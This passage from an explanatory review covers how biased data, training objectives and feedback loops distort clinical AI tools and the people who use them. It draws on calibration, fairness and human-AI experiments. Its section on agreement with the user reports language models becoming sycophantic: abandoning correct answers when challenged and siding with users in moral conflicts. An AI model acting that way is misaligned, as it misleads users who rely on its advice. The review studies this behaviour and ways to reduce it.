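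Weighting only makes recorded cases count for more. If the test set had no dense scans at all, the formula would divide by zero, and nobody could calculate the tool's 20 per cent error rate on them from the data. Weighting also assumes that the recorded women in each group resemble the unrecorded ones. Suppose half of the women with dense breasts live too far away to attend, and the tool would be wrong on 30 per cent of their scans. The true error rate for the region is then 15 per cent, but the weighted estimate is still 12.5 per cent.

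### Outcomes that nobody observes

Records that include everyone may still lack the outcome for most of them. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, no one can find out whether he would have come back to court or committed another crime, so a program that learns from court records has outcomes only for the people whom judges released.

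Selective labels can make a screening tool look perfect. If the example clinic recalls all 107 flagged women and nobody else, its biopsies will find eight cancers, all in flagged women. The tool will seem to have caught every cancer, although it missed two of the ten. In medicine, this old problem is called verification bias.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a decision-maker accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on those cases pushes the model to its most extreme allowed setting, because the cases that might have provided contrary evidence are never accepted.

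Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that selective labels can even reverse a prediction. They studied programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for selected patients. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an ECG, but others can leave it normal.

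Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients with normal-looking ECGs and 1,000 with abnormal ones. In each group, 100 patients have a form of the disease that an ECG can't show. Another 200 patients in the abnormal group have a form that it can. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. When the ECG looks normal, they test 90% of the patients with worrying symptoms and 10% of the others. For simplicity, suppose that the patients with worrying symptoms in the normal group are exactly the 100 who are ill.

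| Patients with the disease | Normal-looking ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Tested | 90 of 180 (50%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Untested | 10 of 820 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A program trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals a higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true of those patients, because doctors had a reason other than the ECG to worry about most of the ill ones. But the program ranks the risk of untested patients backwards, and they are the patients for whom a hospital might most want a warning.

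Weighting by the ECG alone doesn't correct this. The program could count each tested patient with a normal ECG 5.6 times to represent the whole group of 1,000, but half of the weighted group would still be ill. If the hospital had recorded the symptoms, the program could weight patients by their chance of being tested, using 1 ÷ 0.9 for the 90 ill patients and 1 ÷ 0.1 for the 90 healthy ones. This gives the correct totals of 100 ill and 900 healthy. Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation, where weighting worked when it used the true chance of being tested but not when it used only the program's input.

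Three ECG models were trained on catheterized emergency patients to predict who would get a stent or a bypass. When only one of two catheterized patients got the treatment, the models gave that patient the higher score 74 to 77 per cent of the time. When only one of two untested patients had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days, the models gave that patient the higher score just 38 to 48 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

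Those two tests used different outcomes, which could explain part of the drop. Another comparison used the same outcome and patients and changed only what the model was trained to predict. Schubert and colleagues trained these models on patients from a hospital in Chongqing who had all had their arteries examined. A model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which usually show on an ECG, ranked the untested patients correctly in 71 per cent of pairs. A model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show, did so in 31 per cent, and a model for all forms together did so in 52 per cent.

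The unstable angina result has another possible cause. Heart attack patients counted as negative examples for that model, so it may have learned to give low scores to any ECG that looked like a heart attack. This explanation doesn't apply to the model for all forms together, which had become almost useless. But a model for a milder type of heart attack that can also leave the ECG normal still ranked 68 per cent of pairs correctly, which fits the theory less well.

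Schubert and colleagues point out that invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer, can be invisible on a mammogram, so doctors find it by other means. A mammography tool trained on every biopsy-confirmed cancer would therefore learn partly from images that show no sign of the disease.

The hardest part of the problem is that the decision-maker may have known things that aren't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two requirements for an exact answer. Among cases that look alike in the records, whether the outcome is missing must be unrelated to what the outcome would have been. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of being observed. If a judge or doctor acted on something unrecorded, the data may support only a range of answers.

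### Labels that stand for something else

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of the one people care about. For example, a screening tool trained on radiologists' past recall decisions would learn what radiologists find suspicious, and would repeat their misses.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial program that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients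 receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

The error was to treat cost as a measure of need. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed it, because models can predict cost equally well for both groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the original researchers' caution that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not hold elsewhere.

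Designers can test for a bad proxy if they have a better measure for at least some patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returns to the cost example with a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data available. The researchers labelled the same patients by total cost, avoidable cost and number of active chronic conditions, and report that their method could use this sample to find the label that introduced the least bias. Somebody still has to think of the alternative labels, and a count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

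### Advice that changes the next data

A *feedback loop* arises when a tool's output changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how this can make a useful warning look like a false one. Suppose a tool correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 per cent risk of dangerously low blood pressure. The staff treat them early and halve the risk, so 20 patients develop it instead of 40. The tool then seems to have predicted twice the actual risk. If its makers retrain it on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a risk of 20 per cent, and the staff may stop treating them early. If they do, 40 in 100 will again develop dangerously low blood pressure.

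A feedback loop can also hide harm. If a program predicts that certain patients will do badly, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, and the program still looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this happens, and shows that a program whose predictions get worse after its introduction may be helping patients. Accuracy in use is therefore not enough to show whether a program helps patients. A hospital would also have to know which patients were treated differently because of the prediction.

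Users' reactions to a device can also change the data it collects. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer* (2026) gives the examples of people who wear a heart monitor differently after an alert and drivers who switch off a warning system after too many needless warnings. The device then records different people and different behavior, and retraining it on the new data isn't guaranteed to improve it.

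### People also learn from samples

Psychologists usually look for the causes of a biased judgement in how people remember and reason. In *Beware of samples!* (2000), Klaus Fiedler proposed looking earlier, at the information people had received. Nobody can directly see a risk or another person's ability, so people infer them from samples, which are often lopsided. In Fiedler's view, people can't recognize and correct for the way a sample arose, so its bias carries over into their judgements.

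In a well-known example, people mistakenly think murder is more common than suicide. Murders may come to mind more easily, but newspapers also report them more often than suicides, so even someone who remembered every report equally well and counted them correctly would make the same mistake. To separate the two explanations, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches* (2023), suggest recording what each person saw and comparing it with what the person concluded. If the bias is already in what the person saw, it came from the environment; otherwise, it must have arisen in the person's thinking.

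Small samples can mislead people even when the samples are unbiased. A tool that is right nine times in ten has a 59 per cent chance of being right in all of a new user's first five cases. Most new users who judge the tool only by those cases will therefore overestimate its accuracy. A more cautious user, who begins by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, would estimate 86 per cent after five successes.

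### The hot stove effect

People also decide how large their own samples will be. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may never touch it again, and so never find out when it is cold. Clinicians who stop consulting a tool after a few bad results likewise won't learn if the vendor improves it. A colleague who overrates the tool keeps using it, sees its mistakes and revises her opinion.

Denrell and March (2001) argued in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that people and organizations that repeat what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new or risky ones. They named this the *hot stove effect*. An observer may mistake the bias for timidity or resistance to change, but learning alone can produce it.

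The effect can occur even if nobody gives up an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. Suppose the true average is 0. If the first two results average +1, ten more should bring the overall average down to about 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more should bring it up only to about −2 ÷ 3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts have more influence on the overall average. When the results vary with a standard deviation of 1, learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero.

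Careful reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that ideal learners, who account for the size of their samples, are right on average. But under his assumptions, most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

None of this work tested people with AI tools, so applying it to the clinician is an inference. Her situation also differs in that the tool's flags may stay on her screen even if she distrusts it. She soon learns from further tests when she has followed a false flag, but she seldom learns when she has dismissed a correct one. This imbalance could gradually make her rely on the tool too little.

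### Physicians and a false label

The data can also be biased in the tool's favour if people follow its advice and so produce few cases that could contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this kind of learning with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

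The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they were treated. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each labelled group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates, which was 50 in Experiment 1 and 0 in Experiment 2.

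The numbers of recoveries below follow from the average number of patients treated and the recovery rates that the researchers had set.

| Average per physician | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (drug works)** | | |
| Patients treated, of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recoveries expected, of 30 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Rated effectiveness (right answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
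| **Experiment 2 (drug does nothing)** | | |
| Patients treated, of 30 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Recoveries expected, of 30 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (right answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In Experiment 1, the physicians' own choices skewed the results they saw. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65 per cent of that group recovered, compared with 48 per cent of the other. To a physician who looked only at how many people in each group recovered, the label would have seemed correct. Physicians needed to compare treated and untreated patients to detect the error, but on average they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The mistaken label also led to about five fewer recoveries in the other group, because those patients missed out on a drug that would have worked just as well for them.

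That explanation cannot account for the results of Experiment 2. The same number of patients recovered in both groups, regardless of how the physicians treated them, yet the ratings still differed by 20 points. The physicians' choices did change how often treatment and recovery occurred together, which was about 16 times in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other. People who count these cases and overlook untreated patients who also recovered will think the drug works, and works better in the first group. By the test that Fiedler and colleagues propose, the error required both an unbalanced sample and a poor way of interpreting it.

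The results fit this account but don't prove it. In both experiments, physicians who gave more doses to the "less sensitive" group also rated the drug higher for that group. For the "highly sensitive" group, this pattern was clear only in Experiment 2. Vinas and colleagues note that they can't tell from this design whether the number of doses caused the ratings, since physicians who already believed in the drug would also have given more of it.

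An earlier experiment with 99 members of the public, reported in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), gives better evidence because the researchers influenced the number of doses themselves. They gave some participants a tight budget for the same effective drug and others an ample one. Participants with a tight budget gave fewer doses to the patients labelled "barely sensitive" and rated the drug lower for them. The number of doses statistically accounted for all of the budget's effect on that rating. But participants with an ample budget treated both groups of patients about equally and still rated the drug higher for those labelled "highly sensitive". The label therefore seems to have affected judgements directly as well as through the choices it prompted.

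The claim that the physicians couldn't learn from evidence is somewhat too strong. In Experiment 1, they left 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and their average rating of the drug for that group was 51, almost exactly right. They overrated the drug where they had hardly any untreated patients for comparison. In Experiment 2, however, they had about 19 untreated patients in the "less sensitive" group and still rated a useless drug at 47.

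Trusting the label may also have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to an established system often makes sense in a hospital, and that real doctors have far more information about each patient. No group in their experiments saw the same labels from a human source or worked without labels, so the experiments can't show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. The 2025 participants made similar mistakes with labels that were not attributed to an AI.

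### Collecting the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to find out what happens in cases where the outcome would normally stay unknown. In a *random audit*, a hospital picks some of these cases at random and checks them. If the physicians had left ten randomly chosen patients in each group untreated, they would have had a fair comparison. Compared with treating everyone, five fewer patients per group would have recovered in Experiment 1 and no fewer in Experiment 2, but the physicians couldn't have known in advance which experiment they were in. Random audits are harder for courts because few people would accept releasing dangerous defendants at random to improve the data.

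Audits cost less in screening, where the check might be an ultrasound scan, but missed cancers are rare. Suppose the clinician rejects 57 of the tool's 107 flags, and two of the 57 women affected have cancer. Checking 100 women whose flags were rejected would find about 3.5 cancers, compared with 0.2 among 100 women the tool didn't flag. A clinic with a small budget should therefore start with the rejected flags. Those checks would also show the clinician when she had been wrong to reject the tool's advice. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and properly following up even a random 200 of them might have shown whether they were rejecting too many.

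If the clinic checks only rejected flags, though, it will learn nothing about the cancers the tool missed. It could check half of the rejected flags and one in 50 of the unflagged scans, then weight the results by 2 and 50. This works because the clinic sets the sampling rates and so knows them exactly. But it would find only about one unflagged cancer for every 25,000 women screened. Linking its records to a cancer registry would be cheaper and cover everyone, but the clinic would have to wait years and would count some tumours that weren't there at the time of the scan.

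*Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a method for deciding which missing outcomes to collect first when checking claims about the worst outcomes a model might produce. For each group of missing outcomes, it estimates how much uncertainty about that risk the data would remove, divides by the cost of collecting them, and starts with the highest result. The ranking is best only for a fixed model and that particular question, so a clinic with a different question would need another ranking.

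Sometimes nobody can collect the outcome at all. For instance, treatment decisions determine which patients' neurological recovery anyone can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates such cases from those with a known outcome and has experts estimate what would have happened. It also mentions an earlier method that uses differences between decision-makers. If a hospital randomly assigned scans to a cautious clinician and a relaxed one, the cautious one would recall more patients, revealing outcomes missing from her colleague's records. A model can also fill in missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes for comparing groups when the outcome is known only for accepted people. But experts' estimates may contain the mistakes a hospital wants to detect, and a model trained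 on accepted cases may be wrong about the rejected ones.

All of these methods depend on records of how the data were produced. For each scan, the clinic would need to store the tool's version and score, whether the clinician saw the score before deciding, what she decided, and why she ordered any further test. The reason for the test is easy to leave out because the tool doesn't use it to make its prediction. But in the ECG example, symptoms had prompted the tests, and without a record of them no weighting could correct the ranking.

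Audits and records can also limit the hot stove effect. After clinicians stop using a tool, a hospital could keep it running in the background and occasionally show them how well it would have done. Asking them to keep using it on a few scans would also work, but Denrell and March point out that whatever protects people from giving up on a good option too early also makes them stay longer with a bad one. Running the tool in the background avoids most of this problem, because bad advice can't mislead clinicians who don't see it until the case is closed.

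## Bias in the algorithm and its correction

A program trained on complete and accurate hospital records can still be misleading. Suppose 55 in 100 spots of a certain appearance are cysts and 45 are benign lumps, and nothing on the scan tells them apart. If designers reward the program only for correct answers, its best strategy is to call all 100 spots cysts, so it never reports a lump. The fault lies in the *objective*, the quantity the program is trained to maximize. A program can also attach the wrong probability to an answer, and a language model may change its answer depending on how a question is worded.

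### Making scores match outcomes

To check a tool's confidence scores, designers group past cases by score and count how many in each group had the disease. The table shows these counts for 1,000 of the doubtful scans that colleagues send to the clinician, half of which show cancer.

| Tool's score | Scans | Scans with cancer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 26 (13%) | 12.5% |
| 10% | 200 | 48 (24%) | 25% |
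| 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 152 (76%) | 75% |
| 98% | 200 | 174 (87%) | 87.5% |

The tool's low scores understate the risk of cancer and its high scores overstate it. If the clinician relied on the scores and recalled only women who scored above 10 per cent, she would send home all 200 women with a score of 2 per cent, 26 of whom have cancer. The average gap between the score and the observed cancer rate, called the *expected calibration error*, is 10 percentage points. A *reliability diagram* plots the observed rates against the scores, and for a perfectly calibrated tool the points lie on the diagonal.

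*Temperature scaling* corrects the scores with a single number, T. A neural network computes a raw number for each possible answer, then converts these numbers into probabilities. Designers divide the raw numbers by T before this conversion and tune T on verified cases, as *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes. For a yes-or-no question, a T of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a score of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75 per cent (3 to 1). The last column of the table uses this T, and the average gap falls to 0.6 points. The best T is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024).

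*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. But because it applies the same number to every prediction, it can't correct a tool that is overconfident about cancer but accurate about healthy women.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of disease. Designers calculate the share of verified cases with cancer at each score. Wherever the share falls as the score rises, they pool the neighbouring groups, repeating this until the share no longer falls. Suppose cancer appears in 20 of 100 scans with a score of 30 per cent, 32 of 100 with a score of 40, and 28 of 100 with a score of 50. The scans scored 40 and 50 both get a corrected score of 30 per cent. The method can fit more patterns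 of error than temperature scaling, but it needs more verified cases and erases some differences between scores.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compares isotonic regression with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores. In one test on American census survey data, a measure of calibration error across many groups fell from 0.047 to 0.032 with isotonic regression but rose to 0.41 with Platt scaling.

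### Accurate scores in overlapping groups

If the tool gives 400 women a score of 20 per cent and 80 of them have cancer, the score is right on average, but it can still be wrong for particular patients.

| Women with cancer | Dense breasts | Ordinary breasts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| 50 and over | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| All ages | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

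A woman under 50 with dense breasts would get a score of 30 per cent if designers corrected the scores by density and 25 per cent if they corrected by age, but her actual chance is 40 per cent. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) makes the general point that separate corrections fail when groups overlap or are too numerous to list.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires scores to match outcomes at every score level in every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. Designers can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and a score level where the score is off by more than a set tolerance, then shifting those scores. In the example, they might first give a score of 30 per cent to women with dense breasts and 10 per cent to the rest. They would then find that, among the women scored at 30 per cent, the under-50s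 have a 40 per cent chance of cancer and the older women 20 per cent. Correcting this makes the scores right in all four groups.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, and each group needs enough verified cases at each score level. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, many of which would contain few past cancers or none. If the records lack a characteristic, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows that designers can use predicted group membership to lower the upper limit on the error in the real groups. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that some models had low multicalibration error from the start, so they needed little correction. But a hospital may find it hard to check a vendor's claim, because measuring a finished tool's multicalibration error can take more computation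 than building a multicalibrated tool.

### Why some fairness goals conflict

Multicalibration gives a score the same meaning in every group, but error rates can still differ between groups. For example, a condition might affect 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B. If a tool detects 80 per cent of the cases in each group, and 80 per cent of its flags in each group are right, it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the people without the condition in group A and 5 per cent in group B.

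| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Cases detected | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

No designer can equalize the false alarm rates while keeping the other figures, because

false alarm rate = detection rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [share of flags that are wrong ÷ share that are right]

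The news organization ProPublica cited unequal error rates as evidence that a program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend was racially biased. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such differences follow directly when a program without predictive bias is applied to groups with different reoffending rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that unless two groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, a score that is calibrated in each group can't also have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome and among people without it.

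The designer therefore has to decide which inequality does less harm. People without the condition in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at a scan, but much less so if it leads to more time in jail. Raising group A's threshold until its false alarm rate fell to 5 per cent would make the tool miss more of that group's cases. Lowering group B's threshold until its rate reached 20 per cent would detect some extra cases but give 120 more people false alarms. A more accurate tool or a milder response to a flag would ease the conflict. The base rates also need checking, since biased records can distort them.

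### Anchors and frames in language models

Researchers can test a language model for bias by asking the same question twice and changing only an irrelevant detail. For anchoring, *CogBias* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a disease's prevalence is above or below 80 per cent, then requesting an estimate, and repeating both steps with a low number. *Framing* means presenting the same facts more or less favourably.

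In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. In one of their examples, a surgeon with an 83 per cent success rate sounds better than one with an 11 per cent mortality rate, but loses more patients. On average, between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers fitted the bias being tested. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9 per cent, but increased the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character by up to 8.8 per cent. However, an answer that fits a bias may have another cause, so comparing it with the answer to a neutral version of the question gives better evidence.

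Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made that comparison with 30 management scenarios and seven models, and asked each version ten times. Anchors moved answers towards themselves by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale, or about a step and a half on an 11-point scale, and all seven models showed this effect. Framing moved answers by 34 per cent of the scale, but in the opposite direction to the usual human bias. A hospital that checked only for human-like framing bias would miss this considerable effect of irrelevant wording.

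Asking the same question ten times made the measurements steadier but couldn't remove the bias, because every repetition contained the same anchor or frame. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that did not. However, the test covered only fairly short reasoning, and GPT-5.1 reasoned about the same small amount whatever limit Kraishan set. Asking a model to restate the numbers in the question reduced bias in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 1.5 per cent of the scale, which could be due to chance.

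*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. Models may discount a number more readily when it comes from an opponent with something to sell. Until someone directly compares negotiating a price with answering a clinician's question, a clinician can't assume that a model's longer reasoning has removed the effect of a number in her question.

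### The order of the options

A model may also favour an option because of its place in a list. Some answers change at random, so researchers need to know how often the model's answer changes when the same request is repeated. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares the model JEV with language models, JEV chose the same winner in 98.6 per cent of repeated requests, but changed its choice in about 9 per cent of cases when the two options swapped places. On simpler questions, a recent language model tested in *Maya a1* (2026) changed its answer on no more than 2.4 per cent of items in any set.

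The order in which a model sees two options affects its choice more when the judgement is hard. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared original machine-learning research with a version that contained a planted flaw, and often chose the original in only one of the two orders. In that order, the more capable models had usually identified the flaw. They were able to find it, but the order affected whether they did.

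Repeated sampling can help correct for order bias if the answer options are listed in a different order each time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models grade each item ten times, with the possible grades listed either in a fixed order or in rotation. Rotation brought the results closer to human judgements in 8 of 12 comparisons and was never clearly worse, but the gains came from the models with the strongest order bias.

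Earlier answers in a conversation may also influence later ones. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged 21 items in a row. When the clearly positive items came first, the share of "no" answers rose from 7 to 100 per cent, though much of that rise was correct because the clearly negative items came last. Mixing the items removed the rise, but the models still leaned towards "no" overall. A clinician who wants independent opinions on several scans would do better to start a new conversation for each one.

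### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes several tests for it. Researchers can state an opinion and count how often the model agrees, or challenge a correct answer and count how often it switches to a wrong one. They can also check whether it offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

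*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier results. In one experiment, challenging answers with "Are you sure?" made all ten models less accurate. In another, 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48 per cent of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took.

This makes agreement weaker evidence. In the earlier example, when the clinician and an equally accurate, independent tool agreed on a doubtful scan, they were right about 94 per cent of the time. If the tool is a language model that is given her view first and copies it half of the time, the figure falls to about 86 per cent. She can avoid this loss by asking for the model's opinion without giving her own.

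A user may have little reason to suspect a problem with the algorithm. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust and dependence. Trust gained this way doesn't depend on the quality of the advice.

Prompting can reduce sycophancy if the instruction is specific enough. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' answers shifted when a prompt leaned one way or the other. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking it to consider what it would answer under the opposite assumption cut sycophancy to nearly zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

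It is less clear which changes to training would help. Many researchers blame training on people's preferences, since people tend to reward flattering answers. But one study found sycophancy in models that hadn't yet had this training, though a later test of OpenAI's models didn't reproduce the finding. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead disabled a few internal components that carried the user's opinion. This substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. However, a different set of components responded to "Are you sure?", so a fix for stated opinions might not work for vague challenges.

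### How people pick up a machine's bias

People can learn a bias from a machine and then apply it to cases where they have seen no advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 people. In one experiment, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified groups as sad 65 per cent of the time.

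New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" 50 per cent of the time at baseline and 61 per cent in the last block of trials. When the advice came from other people instead, their bias didn't grow. Participants who worked with the network but believed it was a person ended at 55 per cent, so both the advice and its label mattered.

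When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt. It exaggerated the bias when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, calling every group sad because that was the best available guess. The program in the opening example called every spot a cyst for the same reason.

The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. After looking at some of these pictures, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent before. The share didn't rise among people who had looked at abstract patterns instead.

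Good advice can also change people's judgement. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm had an equally large effect in the wrong direction, but people thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one.

Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but their experiment with faces went only from people to a network and back to people. They didn't train another network on the newly biased participants' answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) explains how the loop could continue in practice, when people check an AI's suggestions and the errors they accept become training data for the next model. Machines may also mostly repeat biases that people already have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that language models' pattern of forecasting errors closely matched that of human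 forecasters before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. A forecaster who consults such a model may have her own mistake confirmed and miss a chance to correct it.

People are more likely to resist a bias they can see. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

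### Correcting the people who used it

People may keep a bias they learned from a tool even after designers repair the tool. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people went on making an AI's mistakes when they worked without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), by the same researchers, tested whether warnings could prevent this. Participants classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. The AI was wrong about every sample with one mix of cells and right about all the others. After 60 samples, the researchers switched the AI off.

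| Errors on the samples that the AI always got wrong | With the AI (%) | After the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no information | 29 | 19 |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17 | 13.5 |

In Experiment 1, the groups differed clearly only in the second half of the trials with the AI. The general warning in Experiment 2 had a clearer overall effect. Neither kind of message clearly stopped people from applying the AI's bias to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In a third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

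Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong didn't stop people from following its mistakes either. In Experiment 1, participants given no information estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, fairly close to the true 17 per cent, yet they followed its mistakes most often. Their trust roughly matched the AI's overall accuracy but wasn't specific to the kind of sample.

The bias can be much larger than these averages suggest. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with medical trainees. After working with a biased AI, trainees working without it made errors on 26 per cent of the cases its bias affected, compared with 1 per cent for trainees who had never used it. On the remaining cases, those who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors. The review notes that they might simply have learned the wrong threshold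 for telling healthy samples from diseased ones.

All of these experiments removed the AI instead of replacing it with a corrected version. The experiment with moving dots suggests that an accurate tool might gradually undo the bias. In it, each person used an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm in varying order, but the reported averages don't separate the people who used the accurate one straight after the biased one. Glickman and Sharot also don't establish how long a learned bias lasts.

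Telling users the right answer after each case may help, but the evidence is mixed. In another experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, people who had received such feedback later correctly judged 56 per cent of cases with a hidden diagnostic sign on their own, compared with 48 per cent for people who had received only advice. The two groups were about equally accurate across all cases, so those given feedback may just have become more likely to diagnose disease.

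A correction can cause new mistakes if nobody announces it. Suppose the clinician has learned from experience that when the tool shows 90 per cent, the chance is really 75. After temperature scaling, the tool shows 75 per cent for the same scan. If she discounts that figure as before, she will put the chance at about 63 per cent. The hospital needs to tell her what changed and show her some cases that the old version got wrong. The tool's designers should also train the next version on biopsy results where they can, because her verdicts may still contain the bias they removed.

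## Trust between machines, and machines' trust in people

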